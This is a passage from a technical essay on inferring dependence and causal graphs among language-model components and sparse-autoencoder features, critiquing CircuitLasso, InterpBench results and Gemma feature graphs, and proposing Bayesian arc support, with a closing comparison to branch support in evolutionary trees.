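| EAP-ig | 2.98 | 49.1 | 2.19 | 27 | 9 |
| EAP | 3.61 | 33.7 | 3.08 | 17 | 14 |
| A graph without edges | – | – | 3.31 | 0 | 0 |

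CircuitLasso is about as accurate as EAP-ig and three times as fast. But the 16 circuits have only 53 edges in total, so an empty graph would have an average of 3.31 errors per case, and none of the methods does much better. CircuitLasso misses 30 of the 53 edges, and missed edges make up 81 percent of its errors. A nonlinear version has a mean error of 2.84 over the 17 tasks but takes 3.7 times as long.

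All seven of CircuitLasso's false edges come from two cases. In a model that classifies number sequences as rising, falling or constant, it finds none of the three true edges and adds two false ones. In a model that extracts the unique tokens of a string, it finds two of the eight true edges and adds five false ones. In each of the nine simplest circuits, which have two true edges, EAP-ig misses exactly one. This odd regularity may be due more to how the comparison counts edges than to the methods.

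The IOI model strongly affects the overall averages, which imply about 16 errors on that task for CircuitLasso and EAP-ig but only 12 for EAP, the weakest method on the other tasks.

The comparison also omits ACDC, a strong competitor that removes edges one at a time and measures the effect. When Gupta and colleagues tested it, ACDC clearly outperformed EAP and did about as well as EAP-ig. They also noticed that gradients in these models are very small, which may put EAP at a disadvantage. They scored each method over a range of cutoffs, whereas the structural Hamming distance describes a single graph. A weaker penalty might let CircuitLasso find more of the 30 missing edges while adding more false ones.

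### Hunger and "-self" in GPT-2 small

Yin and colleagues then applied CircuitLasso to SAE features of GPT-2 small. They used 8,551 sentences from a data set on grammatical acceptability and recorded 32,768 features at the output of each of the 12 layers. They averaged each feature over each sentence and predicted each layer's features from the previous layer's. Two neighbouring layers have more than a billion possible arcs between them. A final regression used the features of layer 12 to predict whether a sentence was acceptable.

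Some of the arcs are easy to interpret. A feature for words ending in "-self" continues through every layer from 8 to 12, although the one in layer 11 responds only to "himself". Other arcs are harder to interpret, such as the one from a feature for eating in layer 8 to a feature for hunger and thirst in layer 9. Yin and colleagues call this arc anti-causal because people usually get hungry before they eat. That is a weak reason to doubt it, because a network doesn't have to compute features in the order that events happen in the world.

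Another arc leads from a hunger feature in layer 11 to the "-self" feature in layer 12. Yin and colleagues call it spurious and suspect that the two concepts often occur in the same sentence. The data set does contain sentences such as "He said that himself was hungry." It is hard to tell how common such arcs are, because the researchers chose the published paths for interpretability.

The final regression also seems less sparse than the drawings suggest. About 14 percent of its coefficients, or roughly 4,600 features, exceed 0.41 in absolute value. Its accuracy was 95.7 percent on the training sentences but 72.8 percent on new ones. Accuracy on new sentences was still 69.1 percent under a penalty so strong that it left almost nothing of the coefficients. The features therefore added less than four points, and many of the 4,600 probably fit peculiarities of the training sentences.

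Yin and colleagues tested the circuit by removing its features from GPT-2, and the circuit performed about as well as one from a patching method. But they removed single arcs only by setting coefficients in their regression to zero. Like the Causal Fidelity Score, this test measures how much an arc matters to the fitted equations, but not whether it exists in the network.

### Arc support with a fixed order

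CircuitLasso gives each arc a coefficient but no probability. A fixed order makes a probability much easier to calculate, because each variable's parents can then vary independently of other variables' parents, as in order MCMC.

The posterior then splits into a separate distribution over parent sets for each variable. In *Being Bayesian about Network Structure*, Friedman and Koller (2013) derive the support for an arc from j to i:

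support(j→i) = Σ ρᵢ(U)sᵢ(U) over the sets U that contain j / Σ ρᵢ(U)sᵢ(U) over all sets U

U is a possible set of earlier parents for variable i, sᵢ(U) is the corresponding term of the marginal likelihood, and ρᵢ(U) is the prior weight of U. The parents of all other variables cancel.

Equivalence classes also shrink to single graphs, because equivalent DAGs have arcs between the same pairs of variables and the order allows only one direction for each pair. In the opening three-variable example, the order X, Y, Z leaves eight of the 25 DAGs. Support for X→Y rises from 0.36 to practically 1, although the data haven't changed. Support for an arc between X and Z, which can now only be X→Z, falls from 0.17 to 0.09. This is because the weight was shared by six fully joined graphs and three simpler ones, and is now shared by one of each, with a tenth of it on the fully joined graph.

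Knowing the order also makes the calculation much faster. For 20 variables in an unknown order, the exact algorithm in *Computing Posterior Probabilities of Structural Features in Bayesian Networks* (Tian and He, 2009) takes on the order of 70 billion steps. With a known order, the calculation only requires scoring about a million parent sets.

A known order also makes path probabilities easier to estimate. Friedman and Koller draw a parent set for each variable from its own distribution and combine the sets into a graph. The draws are independent, so no burn-in is needed, and the share of graphs with a path from a feature to the output estimates the probability that such a path exists.

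### Three candidate parents

The remaining question is which earlier variables belong in each variable's regression. Statisticians have long answered it with model averaging. In *Bayesian Model Averaging for Linear Regression Models*, Raftery, Madigan and Hoeting (1997) warn that relying on one selected set of predictors understates the uncertainty, and propose averaging over many sets. The documentation for Stata's model-averaging command, *bmaregress*, calls the resulting support for a predictor its posterior inclusion probability.

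Suppose a component T has three candidate parents, A, B and C, all computed before it, and there are 100 prompts. All four variables have variance one. A and B have a correlation of 0.95, and C is uncorrelated with both. The correlations with T are 0.60 for A, 0.57 for B and 0.20 for C. As before, the BIC approximation divides a parent set's weight by 10 for each parent it contains, and all eight possible sets have the same prior probability.

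| Parents of T | Unexplained variance of T | Weight | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.640 | 1.00 | 0.245 |
| B | 0.675 | 0.07 | 0.017 |
| A and B | 0.640 | 0.10 | 0.024 |
| A and C | 0.600 | 2.52 | 0.616 |
| B and C | 0.635 | 0.15 | 0.036 |
| A, B and C | 0.600 | 0.25 | 0.062 |
| C alone, or none | 0.960 or 1 | under 0.00000001 | about 0 |

Adding up the rows that contain each candidate gives a support of 0.95 for A, 0.14 for B and 0.71 for C. The lasso would return A and C if its penalty removes only correlations below, say, 0.1, and A alone if it removes those below 0.3. Neither result would show that C is a borderline case.

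The support for C also depends on the prior, and drops from 0.71 to 0.45 if each additional parent divides the prior weight by 3. The prior matters more as the number of candidates grows. *High dimensional Bayesian inference for Gaussian directed acyclic graph models* (2011) notes that under a fixed order, a uniform prior over graphs gives every permitted arc a prior probability of one half. With that prior, a feature in GPT-2 small would have an expected 16,384 parents in the previous layer, almost twice the number of sentences.

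A computer can score all 1,024 possible parent sets for ten candidates, but 32,768 candidates give more than 500 million sets of just two parents, so sampling is again necessary. MC^3 for regression adds or drops one candidate per step. Every set has the same number of neighbours, so the correction N(G)/N(G′) is always 1. The sampler also never has to check for loops. Each feature gets its own walk, so the walks can run in parallel.

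### Activations without noise

The marginal likelihood treats whatever the parents don't explain as random noise, but in a language model this residual is the error of the linear approximation. The error depends on the activations, so a candidate that isn't a parent can still help predict it.

Suppose X follows a standard normal distribution, Y equals X when X is positive and 0 otherwise, and Z is the square of Y. Z depends on X only through Y. But a linear regression of Z on Y fits badly, and adding X removes part of the error. The partial correlation between X and Z given Y is −0.35. With 100 prompts, the direct arc X→Z has a support of about 0.98, and more prompts bring it closer to 1. The support is overconfident because the model is misspecified, a problem biologists know well from evolutionary trees.

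A separate problem arises when some features determine others. If Y is a function of X in the chain X→Y→Z, then Y adds no information about Z once X is known. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) uses this example to show how faithfulness fails, because the graph has an arc from Y to Z and doesn't imply this independence. Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024) give a similar example in *Factored space models*, with a list of numbers, their mean, and a third variable that depends on the mean. Either the list or the mean alone is enough to predict the third variable, and no DAG represents all the independences in this system.

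In a regression, several parent sets then fit equally well. If B in the previous example were an exact copy of A, both would get a support of 0.52, even though T almost certainly depends on at least one of them. The "-self" features of GPT-2 could behave like this if the feature in layer 12 could have parents in any earlier layer, because the four in layers 8 to 11 would be rough copies of one another. With 100 prompts, four exact copies would each get a support of about 0.29. It would be better to report the probability that at least one of the four is a parent.

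The posterior can also favour the wrong set. Suppose a component Z computes its output from the sum of two features, X₁ and X₂, and an unrelated component Y happens to compute the same sum. Y alone predicts Z as well as X₁ and X₂ do together, with one coefficient instead of two. With 100 prompts, the false arc Y→Z has support 0.92, and each of the true arcs has 0.16. With 10,000 prompts, the false arc's support rises to 0.99.

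*Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021) lists several ways to detect such relations, including looking for variables with no remaining uncertainty once others are known. Detection shows that Y and the pair X₁, X₂ are interchangeable in the data, but not which of them Z is computed from. *Efficient Neural Causal Discovery without Acyclicity Constraints* (2021) explains that only an intervention on the determined variable can identify its role. In a transformer, we can do this with one patch that changes Y but not X₁ or X₂, and then check whether Z changes.

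### Missing causes in the residual stream

CircuitLasso's order prevents a later layer from appearing as the cause of an earlier one, but two features can still have a common cause that is missing from the data. Suppose a feature U in layer 8 influences A in layer 11 and T in layer 12, with a correlation of 0.6 with each, and A has no effect on T. A and T then have a correlation of 0.36. With 100 prompts, the arc A→T gets a support of 0.09 if U is among the candidates and 0.99 if it isn't.

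U can affect layer 12 without passing through A because the residual stream carries the contributions of all earlier layers forward. When the variables are the outputs of single attention heads and MLPs, a component can read the output of any earlier one. Leaving out a layer therefore removes possible common causes of everything after it.

The situation is a little better when the variables are SAE features of whole layer outputs. The output of layer 11 is the full residual stream, so everything that layer 8 contributes to layer 12 has to pass through it. A perfect SAE at layer 11 would capture all of it, but real SAEs leave a reconstruction error, which can carry information from layer 8 that doesn't appear in any feature. Averaging over tokens loses more information, because an attention head in layer 12 may depend on where in the sentence a feature occurs.

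This could explain the arc from hunger to "-self". The strongest "-self" feature in layer 11 responds only to "himself", while the one in layer 12 also responds to "myself" and "itself". If the layer 11 features represent the other forms poorly, any feature that tends to occur in the same sentences becomes a useful predictor, and the arc would stand in for information that the SAE missed.

With 8,551 sentences, even faint dependence of this kind would get high support. If the prior gives each feature an average of one parent among the 32,768 candidates, then under the BIC approximation an arc reaches a support of 0.5 when the correlation between parent and target, given the other parents, is only 0.06. At a correlation of 0.08, the support is practically 1. Even a strict prior therefore gives little protection against small errors in the SAE.

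### The dependency-skeleton defence

Yin and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. Their aim is a "dependency skeleton", a sparse summary of which recorded components influence which others. They don't claim to recover a complete causal graph, and they advise against reading the coefficients as exact causal effects. They give three main arguments that the skeleton is informative even though the assumptions fail.

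The CircuitLasso paper correctly argues that the criticism of NOTEARS by Reisach and colleagues doesn't apply to its method, because the architecture supplies the order of computation, so the variances can't determine the direction of an arc. But scale may still affect which arcs survive. The paper describes rescaling the predictors but doesn't mention rescaling the targets. If the targets keep their original scale, the same penalty removes more arcs into a component with small activations than into one with large activations.

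They also argue that a true dependence will almost always have a nonzero linear coefficient, even if the relation is curved. That is a reason to expect few missed arcs, but it doesn't protect against false ones. In the example with the squared variable, X→Y and Y→Z both have nonzero coefficients, and so does the unwanted X→Z. If X→Z is counted as correct because X influences Z indirectly, the skeleton no longer separates direct from indirect influence. Separating them is much of the reason for using a regression instead of a table of correlations.

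Finally, they describe the skeleton as conservative because the penalty removes weak dependences, whatever their source. It does, but a missing common cause can produce a strong dependence, like the correlation of 0.36 above. The seven false edges on InterpBench seem to support their view. However, each of those models runs a single small algorithm, and the test used components rather than SAE features, so it had no SAE error and few opportunities for hidden common causes. Their argument may hold for small models with every component recorded and still fail for GPT-2.

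Arc support wouldn't avoid these objections, since it would use the same columns and usually the same linear model. Under a fixed order, it would show whether the data distinguish between two possible parents, which a lasso coefficient can't do. But it would be the probability that an arc belongs to the skeleton, and a separate test would be needed to find out how often such arcs exist in the network.

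### A calibration test on InterpBench

One could use InterpBench to test whether arc supports are well calibrated, because the true circuits of its models are known. The test would calculate the support for every possible arc in these models, group the arcs by support, and count how many in each group belong to the true circuit. If the supports are well calibrated, about 80 percent of the arcs with a support near 0.8 should belong to it. No published study appears to have done this.

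The variables would be whole components, plus the input and the output. Each component produces a list of numbers, and some of these may nearly determine others. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) points out that such relations can violate faithfulness among the individual numbers even when it holds among the lists. Treating each list as one variable would avoid this, but an arc between two lists of 16 numbers has 256 coefficients, so one would probably have to summarise each list by a few numbers first.

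The number of prompts also matters. Gupta and colleagues trained each model on at least 20,000 inputs. With that many, nearly all supports would be close to 0 or 1, and the group near 0.8 would be almost empty. Repeating the analysis with 50, 100 and 300 prompts would fill the middle groups. The full data would still help check the highest group. If only 70 percent of the arcs with supports above 0.99 were real, those supports would be far too high.

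The main obstacle is the benchmark's small size. The 16 main cases have 53 true edges, so the group near 0.8 might contain 20 arcs. With perfect calibration, about 16 of them should be real, but anything from 12 to 19 would be unsurprising. The test could therefore barely distinguish a true rate of 80 percent from one of 65 percent. Reducing the standard error to 2.5 percentage points would take 256 arcs in this group alone. About 205 of those would be real, almost four times the number of true edges in all 16 cases.

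InterpBench has since gained 69 more models. If their circuits have two or three edges on average, the total would rise to between 190 and 260 edges. Many of the new models only apply a function such as sine, cosine or cube to each number in a sequence, so their circuits may be very similar. Arcs within one model aren't independent either, so the uncertainty should come from resampling whole models rather than single arcs.

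Good calibration alone wouldn't make the supports useful. A two-layer model with four attention heads per layer has 54 possible connections, counting the input and the output. If all 16 main models had this size, about 6 percent of their 864 possible connections would be real. A method that gave every connection a support of 0.06 would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help a researcher identify the real ones. The test should also measure how well the supports separate real connections from false ones, as Gupta and colleagues do for other methods.

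The benchmark can also count an arc as false when it describes a real dependence. This happens when a component outside the circuit responds to one inside it without affecting the output. A researcher could settle such cases by patching the component inside the circuit, holding all others fixed, and measuring the change in the one outside. These models are small enough to test every possible connection this way, although the results may vary with the choice of prompts. Each connection would then have two labels, one for belonging to the circuit and one for direct influence, and the supports might be calibrated for the second but not for the first.

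## Dependence graphs over 131,000 features of Gemma 2 27B

A researcher can test every connection in the small InterpBench models, but a single SAE for a large language model can have more than 100,000 features and billions of possible connections between them. The research post *preliminary results on building graphs from saes* (2026) reports estimated graphs of this size, the largest for Google's Gemma 2 27B. The edges in these graphs have no direction or posterior probability, only a count of how often each one recurs. The same activations would also cause problems for MC^3 that longer runs would mostly not solve.

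### Thirty resamples and thirty shuffles

The features come from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. The project used an SAE for layer 10 with about 131,000 features and ran it on random text from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. On average, about 134 features are active on each token, so 99.9 percent of the values are zero.

One trial has three steps.

1. Calculate the correlations between features, drop those that could easily be chance, and keep the strongest candidates for each feature.
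2. Predict each feature from its candidates with the lasso, after tuning the penalty.
3. Draw an edge between two features if each helps to predict the other.

The project ran 30 trials on random samples from the same data set. Each trial included a control that shuffled the values of each feature separately. Shuffling preserves how often and how strongly a feature fires but removes any dependence between features, so any edges in the control graph are due to chance.

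| Trials in which an edge appears | Edges in real data | Edges in shuffled data | Estimated share due to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 204,609 | 196,273 | 96% |
| At least 2 | 57,047 | 1,981 | 3.5% |
| At least 3 | 31,429 | 110 | 0.35% |
| At least 5 | 15,165 | 1 | 0.007% |
| At least 10 | 5,286 | 0 | 0 |
| At least 20 | 1,389 | 0 | 0 |
| All 30 | 302 | 0 | 0 |

The project accepts up to 10 percent of edges arising by chance, so it keeps the 57,047 edges that appear at least twice. The estimated share arising by chance averages 3.5 percent across these edges and is about 7 percent among those that appear exactly twice.

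These counts also show why shuffling is better than a simple formula. The shuffled data produce about 6,600 edges per trial, and 1,981 pairs appear in more than one trial. Only about two would if the edges fell evenly on the 8.6 billion possible pairs, so some pairs are far more prone to chance edges than others.

An edge that appears in 2 of 30 trials has a frequency of 0.07, but by this estimate it is probably not due to chance. A posterior support of 0.07 would mean the arc is probably absent, so the two numbers aren't comparable.

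The control tests whether two features depend on each other at all, so an edge that exists because both respond to the same topic would pass easily. Shuffling also breaks up runs of tokens from the same text, so it may underestimate how often unrelated features coincide because they appear in the same document.

The author inspected only the 302 edges that appeared in every trial. They connect 227 features, 98 of which form one large component. Four smaller components make grammatical sense: possessive pronouns, forms of "to be" with descriptive context, "which", "who" or "that" followed by a verb, and "has been". Groups within the large component are less coherent, and some mix jargon, code and names. The remaining components are tiny and seem to consist mostly of duplicated features.

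### Edges without a direction

*High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso* explains why to use one regression per variable. For Gaussian data, two variables have no edge if they are independent given all the others, and a lasso regression for each variable can recover this graph when it is sparse. The Gemma post acknowledges that SAE activations aren't Gaussian, so its graph is only an approximation.

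Even with Gaussian data, an edge in such a graph needn't correspond to an arc in a DAG. In the collider X→Y←Z, no arc joins X and Z. But if each has a correlation of 0.6 with Y, their partial correlation given Y is −0.56, and the dependence graph joins all three pairs. Adjacency support for X and Z could still be close to zero in the same data.

*Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Maas, 2026), an ICML workshop paper, applies a similar method to Gemma Scope features. It replaces the correlation screen with "support-based screening", which probably means choosing candidates by the tokens on which they are active. The graphs are again sparse and stable under resampling, and many neighbourhoods link features with related meanings. Neither the similarity of the features' directions nor their raw correlations explain the graphs well, which is some evidence that the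 regressions add information beyond the correlations. Maas also compared FineWeb with WMDP-bio, a collection of biology texts, and found some structure common to both and some specific to each.

### A single coincidence in 10,000 tokens

An average Gemma feature fires on about one token in 1,000. Suppose two unrelated features each fire on 10 of 10,000 tokens, always with the same strength. About one such pair in a hundred will coincide on a token by chance, and a single coincidence gives a correlation of 0.10. The BIC approximation then gives an arc more than 10¹⁹ times the weight of no arc, because a correlation this large would practically never occur by chance in 10,000 Gaussian observations.

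One could record each feature only as on or off. The table compares both approaches for two features that each fire on 10 of 10,000 tokens. The priors are the same as in the proposed GPT-2 reanalysis, except that the sparse prior now divides each arc's weight by 131,072, the number of features. The second column shows how many of the 8.6 billion pairs would fire together on this many tokens if all features were independent and equally frequent.

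| Tokens with both active | Pairs expected by chance | Gaussian score, sparse prior | On/off, equal prior | On/off, sparse prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.5 billion | about 0 | 0.02 | about 0 |
| 1 | 85 million | practically 1 | 0.45 | under 0.0001 |
| 2 | 350,000 | practically 1 | 0.99 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 740 | practically 1 | practically 1 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 1 | practically 1 | practically 1 | 0.998 |

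The Gaussian score would give near-certain support to 85 million false connections, even under the sparse prior. Using on/off data removes this problem, but then the prior largely determines the result. If two features are on together twice, their adjacency support is 0.99 under the equal prior and 0.001 under the sparse prior. The equal prior would therefore give high support to about 350,000 pairs that are on together twice by chance, so the sparse prior is again the better choice.

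Two independent parents of average frequency have only a 1 percent chance of ever firing together in 10,000 tokens. If they never do, BDeu has only its imaginary observations for that combination.

Dombowsky and Dunson (2025), in *Learning discrete Bayesian networks with hierarchical Dirichlet shrinkage*, give an example of how much these imaginary observations matter. A binary variable has one parent with six categories, and there are 25 observations. In one category, all three observations are 1. The estimated probability of a 1 in this category is 0.997 if the prior adds 0.01 imaginary observations of each value, 0.80 if it adds one, and 0.57 if it adds ten. Adding few imaginary observations gives a good estimate for this category but a poor one for another, so no single number suits the whole table.

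Their remedy is to let all the categories share a prior mean that the model learns from the data. This would suit SAE features. When a combination of parent values never occurs in the data, the usual prior assumes that the feature fires half the time, whereas a shared mean would give an estimate close to the feature's overall rate of one in 1,000.

### Models with a separate part for zeros

Biologists have the same problem with single-cell gene measurements, where many genes register as zero in any given cell. *Directed Graphical Models and Causal Discovery for Zero-Inflated Data* (Yu, Drton and Shojaie, 2020) uses a two-part model. Given its parents, a variable is nonzero with probability p, and a nonzero value follows a normal distribution with mean μ. Both μ and the log odds log(p/(1 − p)) can depend on the parents' values and on whether the parents are zero. A parent can therefore affect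 whether a feature fires, how strongly it fires, or both.

Yu and colleagues prove that this model can identify the exact DAG, including all directions, if the log odds contain a separate term for each parent's value. A term for whether each parent is on or off isn't enough, so reducing the data to on/off would lose this advantage. But the Gemma features all come from one layer, so the directions would have no computational meaning.

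The extra realism also takes more computation. Taskin, Choi and Chang (2026) report in *ZIO* that an earlier sampler for zero-inflated counts, which used the same single-arc changes as MC^3, converges slowly and scales poorly. Their method instead searches over orderings of the variables and returns one graph rather than a posterior. Each arc in their model has two coefficients, one for the extra zeros and one for the size of the counts. *DAG Learning from Zero-Inflated Count Data Using Continuous Optimization* (2025) also uses separate coefficients for these two parts.

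A separate model component for zeros may not always be necessary. *Structure learning for zero-inflated counts* (2020) finds that extra zeros may matter little for recovering the graph when the variables have small means, and recommends trying ordinary count models first in such cases. Ordinary count models already predict many zeros when the mean is small, so this finding does not justify using the Gaussian score.

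### Support after a screen

An MC^3 walk over all 131,072 features would have about 1.7 × 10¹⁰ possible arcs to choose from. At eight bytes per arc, Gibby's table of acceptance probabilities alone would take up 137 gigabytes.

A practical sampler would therefore need a screen like the one in the Gemma project. Keeping 20 candidate parents per feature would leave 0.015 percent of the possible arcs. One of Dombowsky and Dunson's algorithms also restricts the search to a moderate number of candidate parents. A sampler with such a screen estimates support only among the graphs that pass it, so every excluded arc gets zero support.

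Suppose the graphs that pass hold a share s of the full posterior, and an arc has support q among them. Its support in the full posterior is then between sq and sq + 1 − s. With s = 0.6 and q = 0.9, that range is 0.54 to 0.94. The sampler can't estimate s because it never visits the excluded graphs.

A correlation screen can exclude a real parent. Suppose A and B have a correlation of 0.7, all variables have variance one, and

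C = 0.7A − 0.49B + noise

B's direct effect on C cancels its association with C through A, so B and C are uncorrelated and the screen drops B. Without the screen, the arc from B to C would have posterior support of nearly 1 with 300 observations.

The opposite error, high support for a false arc, is easier to overlook. A feature with no real parents still has 131,071 candidate parents. If all the features were Gaussian and independent, the strongest candidate would typically have a correlation of about 0.25 with that feature in 300 observations. If this candidate reaches a shortlist of 20 and the researcher sets the prior for one expected parent among those 20, the candidate, considered on its own, gets a support of about 0.98. With a prior for one expected parent among all 131,072 features, its support is 0.007. The prior therefore has to reflect the number of features before the screen.

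### Two near-copies of one feature

Suppose features A and B are near-duplicates with a correlation of 0.99. A influences a later feature C, and their correlation is 0.5. B has no influence on C, but its correlation with C is 0.495 because it resembles A. There are 300 observations, and the four possible parent sets of C have equal prior probability. The table uses the BIC approximation for Gaussian data to separate the problem of duplication from that of zeros.

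| Parents of C | Unexplained variance of C | Weight | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.750 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.755 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| A and B | 0.750 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Neither | 1 | about 0 | about 0 |

A→C has a support of 0.74 and B→C has 0.30. At a threshold of 0.85, as in the T-cell study, neither arc passes and C seems to have no parents, even though the probability that at least one of A and B is a parent of C is practically 1.

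More data would eventually separate A from B. At these correlations, support for A→C reaches 0.85 with about 515 observations. If A and B had a correlation of 0.999, it would take about 5,200. The table also assumes that the sample correlations equal the true ones. In about a quarter of samples of 300 observations, B would fit C better than A by chance and get the higher support.

The method in *preliminary results on building graphs from saes* could lose this connection altogether. In the regression that predicts A from B and C, B explains almost everything, and C gets a coefficient of only 0.013 before any penalty, which the lasso would probably set to zero. Because both regressions have to agree, the edge between A and C would disappear, leaving only the one between A and B. This may explain some of the tiny components of duplicated features in the Gemma graph. The author removed them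 before inspecting the rest, but some of these features may have other connections that the method missed because of their duplicates.

### Split and absorbed features

Near-duplicates are partly a result of how SAEs divide concepts. In feature splitting, a larger SAE replaces one feature with several more specific ones, so "dog" might become features such as "labrador" and "poodle". In feature absorption, a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes a feature for words that start with L, which may not activate on "lion" because a feature for that word is already active.

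Absorption lets an SAE activate fewer features. For example, every lion token starts with L, so the SAE can add the "starts with L" direction to the "lion" feature and turn on one feature instead of two. The post *paper dictionary learning identifiability for understanding* gives a similar argument for why "labrador" and "dog" can't both remain separate features in a dictionary, because every labrador is a dog. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* derives splitting and absorption from the conditions that any optimal dictionary must satisfy. If this is right, better optimisation won't remove them. *A Is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) tested many SAEs on identifying the first letter of a word and concluded that changing an SAE's size or sparsity isn't enough to solve the problem.

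Absorption can make a graph misleading. Suppose "starts with L" fires on 2 percent of tokens and "lion" on 0.1 percent, but they never fire together. Two independent features with these frequencies would coincide only 0.2 times on average in 10,000 tokens, so seeing no coincidences is little evidence of dependence. In a million tokens they would coincide 20 times on average, and seeing none gives an adjacency support of about 0.90 with on/off data and the sparse prior. The dependence is negative, as if "lion" suppressed "starts with L", although every lion token starts with L.

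Feature splitting spreads the evidence for a connection over several features. In the table of coincidences, a pair that was active together on four tokens had a support of 0.998 under the sparse prior. If one of the two features splits into four parts, and each part is active with the other feature on only one token, the support for each part's connection to that feature is below 0.0001.

### Support for groups

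To estimate the support for a group of near-duplicates, a sampler only has to count the graphs in which at least one member is a parent. The members' separate supports aren't enough to calculate the group's support. If A and B have supports of 0.74 and 0.30, the probability that at least one of them is a parent could be anywhere from 0.74 to 1.

This doesn't work for the split feature. The probability that at least one of its four parts has a connection is still only about 0.0001, because no single part has much evidence and the sparse prior penalizes each additional arc. Before calculating the score, one would have to merge the parts into a single variable that is on when any of them is on. The merged variable has four coincidences and again gets 0.998.

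Researchers should choose the groups before looking at the supports, for instance by the similarity of the features' directions. Otherwise they could keep enlarging a group until it passed the threshold. They should also report each group's prior probability of containing at least one parent, which is already 0.94 for a group of four candidates under a uniform prior over parent sets.

The closest evidence that groups of features are more reproducible than single features comes from *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, in which Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the random starting values. About 10 percent of features reappeared in at most one run in twenty, but together these unstable features covered much the same directions in every run.

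In a small artificial example, 20 of the 100 true features lay in a two-dimensional plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run. The features they learned for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the plane itself was partly reproducible. An arc from one of these features would be hard to find again, but an arc from the whole plane might be more stable.

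In GPT-2, the directions covered by the unstable features are far less compact, with an effective dimension about 60 percent that of the full activation space, so they don't form one convenient group. No published study seems to have tested whether the arc supports of groups agree between SAEs.

### An SAE that learns its own graph

Instead of fitting a graph to a finished SAE, one can learn the two together. Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, do this with the Adaptive Graph SAE (AG-SAE). In their graph, a parent is a broader feature rather than a cause. A feature can have no parents, one parent or several, and the method judges each parent set as a whole. It accepts a set if

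- all the parents are usually active when the child is active;
- their combined contribution resembles the child's more closely than that of any smaller set or any other set of the same size, by a fixed margin;
- the child still improves the reconstruction when all its parents are present.

The method adds the accepted sets in order of score and skips any that would create a loop. It then uses the graph to retrain the SAE. One step reduces absorption by splitting a child's direction into a part that belongs to its parents and a remainder. For "lion", this would return the "starts with L" part to the general feature. The method then builds a new graph from the revised features and repeats until the graph and the features change little.

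In an artificial test with 24 features, AG-SAE recovered every parent set. On layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, its graph gave parents to 7,091 of 30,720 features, and 1,670 of these had more than one. Shen and colleagues checked a sample of the relations on new data to see whether they predicted reliably, whether the child made a separate contribution, and whether another language model rated their meaning as sensible. About 70 percent passed all three checks, compared with 41 percent when they searched for a graph after training an ordinary SAE.

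Choosing complete parent sets seems to produce more reliable relations than choosing parents one at a time. With the SAE held fixed, it raised the share of multi-parent relations that were predictively reliable from 35 to 66 percent. Bayesian scores also evaluate complete parent sets, so MC^3 could have the same advantage.

AG-SAE still returns only one graph. In one example, a feature for "appellant" in litigation texts has three parents, which respond to appellate expressions, forms of "appeal", and parties to a lawsuit. This set of parents scores 0.55, and the best alternative set of three scores 0.46. The child feature was active on only 484 of 4.9 million tokens, and the scores don't give the probability that the first set is better. A posterior over parent sets could give that probability if its model suited such sparse data.

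The graph and the SAE also aren't independent evidence for each other, because the SAE's training rewards features that fit the chosen relations. As the SAE changed over five cycles, the number of features with parents rose from 3,125 to 7,091, although Gemma stayed the same. Shen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, sufficiently small changes to the SAE leave the graph unchanged. The proof doesn't cover an SAE trained from a different random start.

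### Arcs in a different dictionary

SAEs trained from different random starts can learn very different features. Paulo and Belrose found that only 30 percent of the features in a 131,000-feature SAE on Llama 3 8B had a close counterpart in a second SAE trained on the same data. If these features were no more likely than others to have connections, only 9 percent of arcs would join two features with counterparts.

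Gerasimov and colleagues report a much higher average reappearance rate for GPT-2, about 75 percent. Their SAEs had an eighth as many features, and they compared only the directions that features write to, whereas Paulo and Belrose also compared the directions that features read from. The unstable features in GPT-2 also fired less often and had little effect on the model's predictions. Restricting a graph to features that reappear in several SAEs would therefore probably lose less than the number of excluded features suggests.

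A feature that reappears in a second SAE can still have different arcs, because an arc is direct only relative to the other variables in the graph. If the second SAE lacks the feature that explains a correlation between two others, the support for an arc between those two can rise from near 0 to near 1, as it did when CircuitLasso's candidates left out a common cause.

A feature that tracks a concept may also have no influence on the model's output. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on artificial grammars. One SAE feature was active exactly when an arithmetic expression needed one more part, but forcing it to high or low values didn't change how many parts the model produced. In Gemma 2 2B, however, Shen and colleagues found clear effects on the output when they added or removed SAE features for first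 letters. This test doesn't cover the arcs between those features.

To find out how much a result depends on the dictionary, one could train ten SAEs, match their features by direction and run the sampler separately for each. The results table would then list each arc's support under each SAE. An entry should stay blank if that SAE has no match for one of the arc's two features, because a zero would mean that both features were present and the data did not support an arc between them.

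## High support for wrong branches in evolutionary trees

Arc support is new to interpretability, but biologists who reconstruct evolutionary trees have reported a similar probability for each branch since the late 1990s. They have found that this probability can be close to 100 percent for wrong branches. The two explanations they have discussed most, a wrong statistical model and observations that aren't independent, both apply to activations.

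### Branch support and the bootstrap

Biologists usually infer a tree from aligned DNA or protein sequences, which form a table with a row for each species and a column for each position, called a site. A clade is an ancestor and all its descendants, so each internal branch corresponds to one clade. A branch's support is the total posterior probability of all trees that contain its clade.

The calculation closely resembles MC^3. As Baele, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) explain in *HIPSTR*, current software takes a random walk through the possible trees, usually with the Metropolis-Hastings rule, and reports how often each clade occurs. Except in very small problems, the walk practically never visits the same tree twice, so the most frequently visited tree would mean little. In an analysis of 516 Ebola virus genomes, the 18,002 sampled trees contained 856,780 different clades, of which only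 177 had a support of at least 0.5.

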